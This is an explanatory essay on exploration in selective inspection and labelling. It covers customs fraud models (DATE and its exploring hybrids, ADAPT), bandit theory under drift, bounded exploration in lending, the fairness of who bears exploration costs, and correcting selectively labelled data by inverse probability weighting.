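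The way the simulation prepares its data may make such learning harder. Kim and colleagues rank importers by their past fraud rates and give those in the top tenth a risk indicator of 1. All others get 0, so an importer that nobody has inspected looks the same as one with a long clean record. They treat product codes, countries of origin and customs brokers similarly.

### Two exploring rules for customs

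The two exploring rules that Kim and colleagues designed, bATE and gATE, build on BADGE, which favours uncertain and varied cases. bATE multiplies each item's BADGE gradient by

$$S = u\,\log(\hat r + \epsilon), \qquad u = 1 - 1.8\,|p - 0.5|,$$

where $p$ is the fraud score, $\hat r$ is the predicted extra duty and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

bATE includes the revenue factor because BADGE does not account for revenue. If two items have the same gradient and fraud score, but DATE predicts €5 of extra duty from one and €5,000 from the other, bATE makes the second gradient about five times as long as the first. Without the logarithm, it would be 1,000 times as long, and a few very valuable items would dominate the selection.

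The uncertainty factor $u$ is 1 for a fraud score of 50 per cent and falls to 0.1 for scores of 0 or 100 per cent. Kim and colleagues chose a minimum above zero so that every item keeps some chance of selection even if the model is overconfident. But confident predictions already have short gradients under BADGE, and bATE makes them up to ten times shorter still, relative to those of uncertain predictions. bATE is therefore even less likely than BADGE to check a parcel with a fraud score near zero, like the smuggled medicine.

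gATE decides each week whether to use bATE at all. It measures how much revenue DATE secures on the most recent four weeks of data. If the result is above a threshold, gATE explores with bATE, and otherwise it picks items at random. The reasoning is that some importers may work out which goods the model selects and change their declarations to avoid it. Very poor results may be a sign of this, and importers can't predict random checks.

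In live use, the switch might come too late, because new fraud among unopened goods would not lower the measured result.

### Results in three countries

In each hybrid rule, DATE selected 90 per cent of the inspected items and an exploring rule selected the other 10 per cent. The table shows revenue scores averaged over 13 weeks. The last column comes from a test on artificial data.

| Rule | M | N | T | Artificial data |
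|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATE alone | 0.596 | 0.832 | 0.156 | 0.303 |
| DATE + 10% random | 0.615 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.291 |
| DATE + 10% BADGE | 0.618 | 0.845 | 0.577 | 0.287 |
| DATE + 10% bATE | 0.613 | 0.846 | 0.576 | 0.292 |
| DATE + 10% gATE | 0.608 | 0.837 | 0.575 | 0.292 |
| Random alone | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| BADGE alone | 0.296 | 0.462 | 0.423 | 0.166 |
| bATE alone | 0.382 | 0.418 | 0.495 | 0.169 |
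| gATE alone | 0.282 | 0.521 | 0.258 | 0.103 |

In country T, DATE alone did little better than chance, even though it retrained every week on a growing set of labels. Choosing a tenth of the items at random raised its revenue score from 0.156 to 0.567 and its precision score from 0.146 to 0.424.

In M and N, exploration raised revenue by at most two percentage points and did not consistently improve precision. In N, DATE alone had a precision of 0.882, and the hybrids ranged from 0.874 to 0.882. In M, adding random checks raised precision from 0.511 to 0.548, but adding bATE lowered it to 0.501. Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so differences this small could be noise.

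The results from M and N suggest that exploration had almost no downside there. One reason is that exploration replaced the items DATE ranked lowest among its selections. In M, the fraud rate was 1.6 per cent and the inspection rate was 10 per cent, so even a perfect selector would use more than four-fifths of its inspections on honest goods. An office in that position loses little by using some of those inspections to learn.

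Exploration alone did much worse than DATE alone in countries M and N. Kim and colleagues conclude that pure exploration can't compete with pure exploitation, but their table contradicts this for country T, where bATE alone scored 0.495 and BADGE alone scored 0.423.

The scores measure the revenue from the selected items, not what the model learned from their labels. When each exploring rule worked alone, random selection scored far below the others, but it would score about 0.1 however useful its labels were. Once DATE accounted for most of the revenue, the exploring rules hardly differed. In T, random selection achieved 98 per cent of BADGE's improvement, and the two rules designed for customs did no better than BADGE. Kim and colleagues advise customs offices to start with a simple exploring rule, which needs no extra computing power.

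DATE alone did slightly better than every hybrid, averaged over five runs, on an artificial dataset of 100,000 declarations from a single year. Of these declarations, 7.6 per cent were fraudulent. Kim and colleagues argue that a year is too short to show whether exploration helps. That is plausible, but it also means an office may have to accept a small loss for a year or more.

### How DATE got stuck in country T

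To find out what exploration changed, Kim and colleagues compared all the items DATE alone selected in country T with those a hybrid selected. Each system selected 410,949 items for inspection over the five years.

| Which system inspected the items | Items | Importers | Fraud rate | Average extra duty per item (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hybrid, for their high scores | 216,935 | 7,547 | 36.4% | 1,882 |
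| Only the hybrid, as exploration | 38,286 | 8,509 | 5.8% | 180 |
| Only DATE alone | 255,221 | 785 | 5.9% | 138 |
| Both, for their high scores | 152,914 | 1,216 | 21.7% | 782 |
| Both, but as exploration in the hybrid | 2,814 | 235 | 5.5% | 129 |

DATE alone selected goods from only 1,392 importers, about 1 per cent of those in the data. It selected 255,221 items that the hybrid did not, and these came from 785 importers, an average of 325 items each. Of these items, 5.9 per cent were fraudulent, compared with 8.2 per cent of all T's imports, so officers would have found more fraud by choosing the same number of items at random.

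The hybrid explored 41,100 items from 8,744 importers. These inspections brought in only about 1.4 per cent of its revenue, but their labels gave DATE data on unfamiliar importers. The hybrid's exploiting part then selected goods from 7,944 importers much more accurately. The hybrid found about 2.4 times as many frauds as DATE alone and collected about 3.4 times as much extra duty. These totals cover all five years, so the large difference in T did not come from one unusual quarter.

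Exploration also widened the range of goods that officers inspected. After five years, the hybrid had selected goods under more than 2,000 tariff codes from which DATE alone had selected none. After three years, its training data already included about 70 per cent of the importers who declared goods in the following week.

An office that used DATE alone would have found fraud in about 12 per cent of its inspections over the five years. This would have been some warning, since the model had achieved 92.7 per cent in a conventional test. But the office's records would not have shown that another selection could find fraud in 28 per cent of inspections, as the hybrid did, so the office might have concluded that importers had become more honest.

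The amount of exploration also helps explain why the result differs from that of Carcillo and colleagues' test on card payments, where five exploratory checks a day were too few to uncover much fraud. The hybrid in country T explored about 160 items a week for five years and found about 2,400 frauds among them.

Kim and colleagues attribute DATE's failure in T to concept drift. Their example is the country's imports under tariff codes beginning with 620, which cover woven clothing. Two countries were the main sources in 2015, but from 2017 the pattern changed sharply and a third country became dominant. What DATE had learned about the old sources would have been less useful for the new one.

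But a change in the source of one product doesn't prove that drift caused the collapse, because the hot stove effect can also narrow a model's selections when trade stays the same. Replaying T's declarations in shuffled order would remove the drift and show how much of the loss remained. Exploration helps in both cases, but an office would need to know the cause to decide whether it could stop exploring when trade is stable.

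### An importer caught after a chance inspection

One importer in country T had submitted 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017. The simulated hybrid had inspected none of them, though eight were fraudulent. On 30 August 2017, its exploring part selected an item declared at 478 dollars and found 71 dollars of unpaid duty. DATE retrained with this label, and the hybrid's exploiting part began selecting the importer's goods. It caught a fraud worth 774 dollars in December and another worth 2,387 dollars the following April.

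The importer had mixed honest declarations with fraudulent ones. A month before the last fraud, it honestly declared goods worth $83,377. DATE by itself detected none of the frauds.

Small and occasional offenders can escape random checks for years. If the hybrid had explored purely at random, each item that DATE did not select would have had about a 1.1 per cent chance of inspection, and the chance of catching at least one of the eight earlier frauds would have been about 8 per cent. Random checks are more likely to catch some of the many importers who commit this kind of fraud than to catch any particular one. Kim and colleagues count 1,652 importers with similar intermittent frauds whose goods the hybrid inspected. DATE alone inspected goods from only 74 of them.

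### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the same goods arrive no matter which ones the rule selects for inspection. The importers in these records expected officers to inspect almost everything. If officers opened only a tenth of the goods, some importers would probably cheat more, and some would study which goods still got inspected. Under DATE alone, a smuggler might notice that officers kept returning to the same importers and register a new company. The simulation would then underestimate the benefit of exploration. But smugglers might also divide their goods among many short-lived companies, and the model would learn little about one company from another's label. The replay can't show which response would be more common, or how many importers random checks would deter.

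The simulated inspection rate is also higher than in most customs offices. Country T received about 16,000 declarations a week, so inspecting 10 per cent and using a tenth of those inspections for exploration gives 160 exploratory checks. At an inspection rate of 2 per cent, there would be only 32. The model would learn about new importers more slowly, but it would also have fewer labels from its own selections and might get stuck sooner.

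Most of the evidence that exploration greatly increases revenue comes from country T. T had the most declarations, the widest range of goods and the highest fraud rate, but with only three countries to compare, nobody can tell which of these differences made exploration so valuable. An office that inspects selectively also can't run the same comparison on its own records to find out whether it resembles T. The best argument for a small exploration share is therefore that it cost almost nothing in M and N and prevented a very large loss in T.

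### Later studies and live trials

*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) repeats this kind of simulation with a fourth African country and a different exploiting model, XGBoost. In the simulations, each country needed a different amount of exploration, and the paper proposes a method called ADAPT to adjust it. Two of its researchers also worked on the first study, and this one also replays fully inspected records, so it provides no evidence about how importers would react.

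The Nigeria Customs Service launched a live pilot of DATE in March 2020 at two ports, Tin Can Island in Lagos and Onne near Port Harcourt. According to the WCO, the plan was to compare the algorithms' results at Tin Can with those of traditional methods at Onne.

In May 2020, Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reported that the pilot had detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. DATE's precision in the conventional test, 92.7 per cent, is about 41 times the 2.24 per cent fraud rate in the test data, so the reported figure may come from that test and not from the ports. Either way, it concerns exploitation, because DATE had no exploration component at the time.

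Kim and colleagues later wrote that they studied exploration because the live pilot had shown drift could be "fatal to the model performance". They published no figures from the pilot. The project's summary, IBS Data Science Group's *BACUDA*, lists later papers on sharing fraud knowledge between countries and on artificial import data, but no live test of the hybrid.

*Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan* (Best, Dobermann and Hayat, 2026) describes a trial that uses random inspections in live customs work for a different purpose, which is to compare the country's existing risk-scoring system with a possible replacement. The existing system rates declarations as high, medium or low risk. Between January and March 2026, the researchers planned to draw about 8,400 declarations at random from all three groups for full document review and physical inspection. The officers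 who assess them don't see the original risk rating, so it can't influence how carefully they look.

Such a sample can show how much evasion each system misses among the goods it rates as safe. The trial's registration, last updated in February 2026, contains no results. The registered trial also does not include retraining, so it cannot show whether exploration improves later selections. To test that, a customs office could draw a random sample every week and train two versions of its model, one with the sample's labels and one without. It could then compare how well the two versions rank each new sample before adding that sample's labels to the first version's training data.

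## How much to explore, and who bears the cost

The main customs simulation used a tenth of each country's inspections for exploration. The earlier parcel office example shows how to calculate whether such a share is worthwhile. The office checks 100 parcels a week, all from a known route, until a route with more fraud opens among the parcels it doesn't check.

If the office makes ten of those checks at random, it detects about five fewer frauds a week while it searches for the new route. Once it finds the route, it can move its other 90 checks there and catch about 82 frauds a week instead of 60. If the search takes four weeks, the office will have caught about 20 fewer frauds by then, and the extra 22 a week will make up for that within another week.

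But the office doesn't know when a new route will open, so it also has to explore while there is nothing to find. In those weeks, exploring means it catches about six fewer frauds a week. After a quiet year and four weeks of searching, the loss reaches about 330 frauds, and the new route must stay open for 19 weeks in all before exploration makes up for this loss. After two quiet years, it must stay open for 33 weeks. An office judged on a single quarter would usually look better if it didn't explore. *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds* similarly concludes that exploration in bandit problems becomes more worthwhile as the horizon lengthens and as the estimates become more uncertain.

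The result also depends on how much evidence officers need before they act. If they move their checks after finding three frauds on the new route, that takes about 30 random checks, or three weeks. Waiting until they find 25 would delay the move by 22 weeks and let about 590 more frauds through.

A simple formula combines these quantities. Suppose fraud moves to a new route every $T$ weeks, and the office needs $N$ random checks to find it. Until then, it misses $G$ frauds a week that it could have caught. Each random check costs $c$ frauds. With $e$ random checks a week, the search takes $N/e$ weeks, so the average weekly loss is

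$$c\,e + \frac{G N}{e\,T}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad e^* = \sqrt{\frac{G N}{c\,T}}.$$

With $G = 30$, $N = 30$ and $c = 0.6$, the office should make about five random checks a week if fraud moves once a year, and about eleven if it moves every quarter. The best exploration share doubles when fraud moves four times as often.

The formula assumes that exploring is worthwhile. If fraud moved every two weeks, the office would lose less by never exploring, because each route would close soon after officers found it. A small route may not be worth searching for either. If it carried only ten parcels a week, nine of them fraudulent, $G$ would fall to 3 and $N$ would rise to about 300. The route would then have to last more than four years to justify any exploration.

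### Fixed and changing worlds

If nothing changes, an office can use what it learns indefinitely, and each new label teaches it less than the one before. Wei found that a decision-maker who discounts the future should eventually stop testing a group with bad results. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) proves more generally that, with discounting, any optimal rule eventually stops experimenting. In a bandit problem, such a rule tries every option but one only finitely many times. The total loss from experimenting can still be large. If each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the optimal rule in some problems gives up almost 99 times the difference between the best and worst expected rewards.

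Drift makes old results less reliable, so the office has to keep testing options it has already rejected. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how much this adds to regret. Let $\mu_t^k$ be the average reward of option $k$ at time $t$. They limit the total change over $T$ choices to a budget $V$:

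$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k\right| \le V .$$

If one route's fraud rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent, that uses 0.3 of the budget, whether the rate jumps all at once or climbs one percentage point at a time.

With $K$ options, no rule can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

If the environment doesn't change, regret over $T$ choices can grow as slowly as $\log T$ when the options clearly differ, or $\sqrt{T}$ when they may be nearly equal. As $T$ rises from a thousand to a million, $\log T$ doubles, $\sqrt{T}$ grows 32-fold and $T^{2/3}$ grows 100-fold.

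The proof assumes an opponent who divides time into periods of $\Delta$ choices and, at the start of each, secretly picks one option to give a slightly higher reward than the rest. If the advantage is about $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, a period is too short to identify the better option reliably. The decision-maker therefore loses about $\Delta \times 1/\sqrt{\Delta} = \sqrt{\Delta}$ per period, or $T/\sqrt{\Delta}$ in total. Shorter periods would increase the loss, but they use up the budget $V$ faster. With a fixed number of options, the shortest periods the budget allows are about $(T/V)^{2/3}$ choices long, which gives a total loss of about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

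Besbes and colleagues also give a rule that comes close to this limit. It uses *EXP3*, a bandit method that makes no assumption about how rewards arise. EXP3 gives each option a weight $w_k$, initially 1, and chooses option $k$ with probability

$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

The second term guarantees every option some chance. After a choice earns reward $X$, the rule multiplies the chosen option's weight by

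$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{K}\cdot\frac{X}{p_k}\right).$$

Dividing by $p_k$ compensates for differences in how often options are selected. An option with a 10 per cent chance of selection gets one-tenth as many updates as one that is always selected, but each update counts ten times as much.

To cope with drift, the rule resets all the weights to 1 after a fixed number of choices. More frequent resets make the rule less dependent on outdated results but discard more useful ones. For two options, 5,000 choices and a budget of 3, the recommended settings are a reset every 157 choices and a $\gamma$ of about 7 per cent. Wei and Srivastava (2021) showed in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that upper-confidence rules can achieve the same order of regret with periodic resets, a sliding window of recent results or a gradual discount on old ones.

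The best settings depend on $T/V$, and so on the speed of drift. If a fixed amount of change is spread over a longer time, drift is slower and exploration can become rarer. If drift continues at the same speed, $V$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the best $\gamma$ stays constant, so exploration never fades and regret grows in proportion to time. Under these formulas, drift that is eight times as fast doubles $\gamma$.

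### ADAPT: a share that changes every week

A customs office doesn't know in advance how fast its trade will drift. Mai and colleagues designed ADAPT (Adaptive Drift-Aware Performance Tuning) to choose the exploration share each week using the data available so far. It treats 21 possible shares, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five points, as the options in a bandit problem. A drift score limits which shares it considers.

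The drift score compares the new week's declarations with those of the previous four weeks. An encoder from the DATE model turns each declaration into 16 numbers. ADAPT then calculates the *earth mover's distance* between the two sets, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose all parcels used to weigh 2 kg, and now a tenth weigh 12 kg. A tenth of the weights have moved by 10 kg, so the distance is 1. To get a score between 0 and 1, ADAPT divides this by the largest value the distance could have, which here is the sum of the two average weights, $2 + 3 = 5$. The score is $1/5 = 0.2$.

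ADAPT uses only shares within 25 percentage points of the score, so a score of 0.2 allows shares from 0 to 45 per cent. It draws one of these at random, using weights from EXP3.S, a version of EXP3. The office selects that share of its inspections at random and the rest with XGBoost.

When the results arrive, ADAPT compares the week's precision, $\pi_t$, with a weighted average $\bar\pi$ of precision so far, in which recent weeks count more. The reward is

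$$R_t = \frac{\pi_t - \bar\pi}{\pi_t}.$$

A good week raises the weight of the share the office used, and a bad week lowers it. (The paper's main equation has a plus sign, but the published pseudocode has a minus sign, which would reverse the effect.) EXP3.S also adds a small amount to every weight so a share with a poor record can recover.

The updates can be so large that one lucky week makes a share dominate. Suppose there are 11 equally likely shares, precision is 40 per cent and the average is 35 per cent. The reward is 0.125, and dividing it by the one-in-eleven chance of choosing that share gives 1.375. With the published learning rate of 3, the share's weight grows by a factor of $e^{3 \times 1.375}$, or about 62.

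The reward also favours exploitation. Random checks lower precision in the week they happen, but their labels improve the model in later weeks. ADAPT credits that improvement to the shares the office uses in those weeks.

### Results in four countries

Mai and colleagues tested ADAPT on the three countries from the first customs study and a fourth, C, with 1.9 million declarations from 2016 to 2019. They also simulated fixed shares from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten points, and picked the one that did best in the last six months. A real office could not know this share in advance. The table shows revenue scores for the whole period.

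| Country | Best fixed share | Score with that share | ADAPT | Pure exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10% | 0.439 | 0.439 | 0.141 |
| C | 20% | 0.278 | 0.283 | 0.261 |
| M | 0% | 0.619 | 0.562 | 0.619 |
| N | 0% | 0.740 | 0.710 | 0.740 |

ADAPT performed nearly as well as the best fixed share in T and C without being given that share in advance, though in T it fell behind over the last two years, with 0.485 against 0.542. It did worse than pure exploitation by six percentage points in M and three in N. An office that doesn't know which country it resembles might accept that risk, since pure exploitation lost 30 points in T.

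The benefits of exploration can take a long time to appear, as they did in Country C. Pure exploitation did better at first, and a 20 per cent exploration share did better only from 2018. Over the whole period, the 20 per cent share had slightly lower precision than pure exploitation (0.266 against 0.278), but in the last six months its precision was higher (0.299 against 0.264).

Most of ADAPT's success came from the drift score. When Mai and colleagues used the score directly as the exploration share, without the bandit, the results were almost the same as ADAPT's in T and N, slightly worse in C and much worse in M. The bandit without the drift score did far worse than ADAPT in M, N and C, and somewhat worse in T.

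But the score was not a reliable guide to the best share. It was around 0.3 in T, where the best fixed share was 10 per cent, and around 0.15 in M, where the best was zero. There is no reason to expect the score to match the best share. If every parcel in the weight example were 100 kg heavier, the change between weeks would be the same, but the score would fall from 0.2 to 0.005. The score also uses no labels, so it can't detect a rise in fraud among familiar goods.

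Pure exploitation tended to earn less revenue when drift was higher. The correlation between the drift score and revenue was −0.55 in T and −0.23 in C after 2018. If the relationship is linear, drift accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in revenue in T and 5 per cent in C. This doesn't prove that drift lowered revenue, because any two series that trend in opposite directions will be correlated.

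The results for new importers are more direct evidence of what exploration adds. In T, ADAPT secured 13.2 per cent of the possible revenue from them, compared with 1.1 per cent for pure exploitation. In C after 2018, the figures were 39.5 and 34.6 per cent.

These results match the first customs study for T but not for M and N, where adding 10 per cent random checks to DATE had raised revenue slightly. Mai and colleagues used XGBoost instead of DATE as the exploiting model, and they inspected only 2 per cent of imports in M, down from 10 per cent. At the 10 per cent inspection rate, random checks displaced few detections of fraud because most inspections went to legitimate goods anyway. At 2 per cent, a good model can fill most of the quota with fraudulent imports, so each random check is likely to replace one. The inspection rate in N was 10 per cent in both studies, but the earlier gain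 there was less than one percentage point and may have been noise.

### Who pays for a label

All these calculations add up gains and losses for the organisation, but exploration also burdens the people the organisation checks, treats or lends to. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one, who would otherwise get whatever looks best now. They also studied how one group can burden another. In one example, a standard upper-confidence rule serves a minority much worse when it also learns from the majority than when it learns from the minority alone. A slight change to the example reverses this, and they prove that no rule can always match the better of the two results. If the cases are varied enough, a greedy rule nearly removes the harm.

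In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues gave an early account of such concerns. They pointed out that large-scale experiments on users are not new, but that autonomous experimentation raises unanswered ethical questions, particularly in services many people depend on, such as transport.

In the parcel example, exploring adds little to the total burden on honest senders but shifts some of it to different people. Before the new route opens, an office that only exploits opens the 40 honest parcels on the known route every week and none of the other 900. With ten random checks, it opens about 46 honest parcels. The chance of a check falls from 100 to 90 per cent for an honest sender on the known route and rises from zero to about 1 per cent for everyone else.

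### Loans just below the cut-off

A bank pays for exploration when borrowers default. The borrowers may suffer too. Wei notes that a default damages a borrower's creditworthiness, though a successful loan might let them own a home. A bank that explores among all refused applicants will make some loans that are almost certain to fail.

In *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021) propose that the bank explore only among applicants who score just below its cut-off $\theta$. The bank accepts everyone who scores $\theta$ or above, accepts those between a lower bound $b$ and $\theta$ with a small probability, and refuses everyone below $b$.

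The lower bound depends on the estimated scores of people who would default. Let $F(x)$ be the share of them who score below $x$, and let $\omega$ be a reference point in this distribution, such as the 60th percentile. The bank sets $b$ so that

$$F(b) = 2F(\omega) - F(\theta).$$

If the cut-off is at the 80th percentile and the reference point at the 60th, the lower bound is at the 40th. Moving the reference point to the 70th percentile raises the lower bound to the 60th, which makes exploration less risky.

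This choice puts $\omega$ in the middle of the range the bank explores. If the estimate is right, about half of the defaulters in that range will score below $\omega$ and half above. If most score above it, the bank raises its estimate, then recalculates the cut-off and the lower bound. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the distributions have a single peak and each reference point lies on the correct side of the cut-off.

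In simulations, a bank that only exploited overestimated the scores of both good and bad borrowers. Unlimited exploration corrected the estimates fastest and led to the fewest wrong decisions overall. But when mistakes far from the cut-off counted much more than those near it, bounded exploration did better.

The proof assumes that the bank knows the shape of each distribution and has to learn only one number for each. This lets the bank draw conclusions about applicants below $b$ without lending to any of them. If some reliable borrowers have very low scores because they have never had credit, the assumption could be wrong without the bank ever finding out.

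The bank can also make exploration cheaper by offering small loans, an option analysed in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025). The labels are less reliable than those from large loans, because some people repay a small loan but would default on a large one. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants would default on a large loan, but 25 of those 50 would repay a small one. If the bank gave all 100 applicants small loans, it would record 75 good borrowers instead of 50.

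Yang and colleagues compare the two kinds of loan over two rounds, with exploration only in the first. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the numbers of applicants in each round, and let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the shares who would default on a large loan and who would repay it. A default costs $L$ on a large loan and $l$ on a small one, refusing a good borrower costs $M$, and $\gamma$ is the chance that a bad borrower repays the small loan. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the bank explores everyone in the permitted range, small loans have the lower expected total cost whenever

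$$\Big(1 - \frac{N_2}{N_1}\Big)\big(L a_0 - M a_1\big) \;\ge\; l\,(1-\gamma)\,a_0 .$$

For example, suppose half the applicants are bad borrowers, $L$ is $10,000, $M$ is $2,000, $l$ is $1,000 and $\gamma$ is one half. The condition then holds as long as the second round has no more than about 94 per cent as many applicants as the first. If later rounds are larger, better labels become more valuable and the theorem gives no guarantee. Small trials can still cost less overall in such cases, as they did in tests on census and credit data with 500 people in each round, although the estimates improved more slowly.

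### When one group of patients tests for another

In medicine, exploration can mean giving a patient a treatment the doctor expects to be worse. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out that this conflicts with the duty to treat each patient as well as possible, and that some subgroups may bear more of the burden than others.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, show that minimising total regret can put the whole burden of exploration on one group. In their simplest example, patients in group A can take drug 1 or drug 2, and patients in group B can take drug 1 or drug 3. Drug 1 is the worst, but doctors have to test it to find out. If drug 1 cures 50 per cent of patients, drug 2 cures 60 per cent and drug 3 cures 80 per cent, each test of drug 1 means 0.1 fewer cures on average in group A and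 0.3 fewer in group B, so the policy that minimises total regret tests it only on group A.

Suppose group A on its own would need 900 tests to be confident that drug 2 is better, and group B, where the difference is larger, would need 100. If they tested separately, group A would lose 90 cures and group B would lose 30. If they share results, 900 tests are enough for both. Under the policy that loses the fewest cures overall, group A still loses 90 and gains nothing from sharing, while group B loses none.

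Baek and Farias propose dividing the tests by the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950 from four conditions for a fair agreement. Let $u_g$ be the number of cures that group $g$ saves compared with learning alone. The solution maximises

$$\sum_g \log u_g .$$

If any group saves nothing, the sum is minus infinity, which rules out the policy with the smallest total loss. In the example, the solution gives 850 tests to group A and 50 to group B. Group A loses 85 cures, a saving of five, and group B loses 15, a saving of 15. Sharing the burden more fairly raises the total loss from 90 to 100 cures.

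They also applied the method to data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. The method spread the benefits more evenly between racial and age groups than the policy that minimised total regret, but total regret was slightly higher.

### Random selection as fair treatment

Random checks reach people whom the organisation has no particular reason to suspect. For goods, *Article 7* of the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement requires members to concentrate customs controls on high-risk consignments but lets them select others at random. It also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination.

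Searches of people are more controversial. American courts generally require *individualised suspicion*, meaning evidence that points to the particular person. Harcourt and Meares (2011), in *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, argue that this standard is misleading because most suspicion rests on traits that many people share, such as running away or having a bulge in a pocket. They would set a minimum level of suspicion and have police choose at random among those who meet it, which would leave officers less room for prejudice.

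Bambauer makes a similar proposal in *Hassle*, which distinguishes two measures. The *hit rate* is the share of searches that find evidence, and the *hassle rate* is the chance that an innocent person gets searched. Suppose a reliable study finds drugs in 60 per cent of Harvard's student rooms. Searching every room would have a high hit rate, but about 2,400 of the 6,000 residents would be innocent. If new software let police detect a common offence cheaply, they could keep the hassle rate down by responding to only a random portion of its alerts.

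Neither proposal would justify exploration of the kind that finds a new smuggling route. Bambauer puts the American standard for a full search at roughly a one-in-three chance of finding evidence. In quiet weeks, a random check at the parcel office has less than a 1 per cent chance. Random selection among suspects can correct errors about people the model already rates as suspicious, but not about people it wrongly rates as low-risk. To find those errors, police would have to search people they have almost no grounds to suspect.

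Choosing exploratory checks by uncertainty could be less fair than choosing them at random. In the hiring study, an exploration bonus led the model to choose more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. A similar bonus in policing could lead to more searches of minorities because the model had less data on them.

When being selected is a benefit, a lottery can also be fair to those who lose. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) applies the philosopher John Broome's argument that everyone with a claim to a scarce good should have some chance of getting it. If several employers use similar models and always hire the applicant with the highest score, the same applicant may be rejected by all of them, and no employer learns whether the model was wrong. A lottery gives that applicant a chance, and if they are hired, the employer gets the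 missing label.

This argument is strongest when claims are about equal or the scores can't distinguish them reliably. If one patient clearly needs a treatment more than another, a lottery with equal chances may give it to the wrong person. Being selected can also harm some people more than others, even when everyone has the same chance. A day's delay for inspection may cost a furniture importer little but spoil a shipment of fresh fish.

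## Training and testing on data the model selected

An organisation that explores can often correct its records for the way it chose the cases. Suppose the parcel office opens the 90 highest-scoring of its 1,000 weekly parcels and ten of the other 910, drawn at random. Officers find 54 frauds among the 90 and one among the ten. Uncorrected, these results give a fraud rate of 55 per cent. But each of the 910 parcels had a 1 in 91 chance of being opened, so each of the ten represents 91 parcels. Counting the one fraud found among the ten 91 times gives an estimate of 91 frauds among the 910, and 145 in the whole week. The true total, once the new smuggling route has opened, is 150.

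### Weighting by selection probability

The general method is *inverse probability weighting*. Let $y_i$ be 1 if case $i$ is fraudulent and 0 otherwise, let $D_i$ be 1 if officers check it, and let $p_i$ be its selection probability. The estimated number of frauds is

$$\sum_i \frac{D_i\,y_i}{p_i}.$$

Case $i$ enters the sum with probability $p_i$ and is weighted by $1/p_i$, so its average contribution is $p_i \times y_i/p_i = y_i$. The estimate is then right on average, even if the model's scores are poor. Correcting policing data for each area's chance of being patrolled uses the same principle.

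In any single week, the estimate can be far off. If a tenth of the ten random parcels are fraudulent, the standard error is

$$910\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10}} \approx 86.$$

A second fraud among the ten would have doubled the estimate to 182, and no fraud would have reduced it to zero. If the office continues for ten weeks and finds ten frauds in 100 random checks, the estimate is still 91 a week, but the standard error falls to 27. After a year at the same rate, the standard error is 12. These estimates are averages over the whole period, so they may not show a recent change.

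The standard error formula fails when every random check is clean, because it then gives zero. If 26 per cent of parcels were fraudulent, ten random checks would still all be clean about once in 20 attempts, so ten clean checks do little to rule out 236 frauds among the 910 parcels. After 100 clean checks, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 27 frauds a week.

The weights also correct the office's estimate of recall. The office caught 55 of an estimated 145 frauds, or 38 per cent, which is close to the true figure of 37 per cent.

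Weighting cannot help if the office always opens only the top 100 parcels. The other 900 then have a selection probability of zero and never enter the sum. The records would be the same whether all 900 were honest or all were fraudulent, so any formula that uses only those records would give the same answer.

### Selection on information the model lacks

Weighting also requires the correct selection probabilities. An office knows them if software selects the cases, but people may choose cases for reasons that nobody records. The November 2026 study *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* shows how misleading the results can be in medicine. It examines models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the disease with catheterisation, an invasive test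 that they order partly because of symptoms and blood results, which the ECG model does not receive.

A made-up example shows how selective testing can distort a model's predictions. Of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 50 have worrying symptoms and a form of the disease that the ECG can't show. The other 950 are healthy. Doctors test 45 of the 50 and 50 of the 950, so 47 per cent of those tested are ill. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and a quarter of them are ill. Doctors test 900 of them regardless of symptoms, and a quarter of those tested are ill. A model trained on the tested patients would predict a higher risk for normal ECGs than for abnormal ones. Among untested patients, however, under 1 per cent of those with normal ECGs are ill, compared with 25 per cent of those with abnormal ECGs.

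Weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of being tested does not help if that chance is based on the ECG alone. All 95 tested patients with normal ECGs get the same weight, so the estimated rate of illness stays at 47 per cent. Weights that also account for symptoms give the correct rate of 5 per cent. The 45 ill patients had a 90 per cent chance of a test and count as 50, while the 50 healthy patients had a 5.3 per cent chance and count as 950, which makes 50 ill patients in 1,000.

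The study's own simulation gave the same result. It scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Among untested patients, a model trained without weights scored 0.378. Weights based on the model's input did not change that score, but weights based on the true testing probabilities raised it to 0.638.

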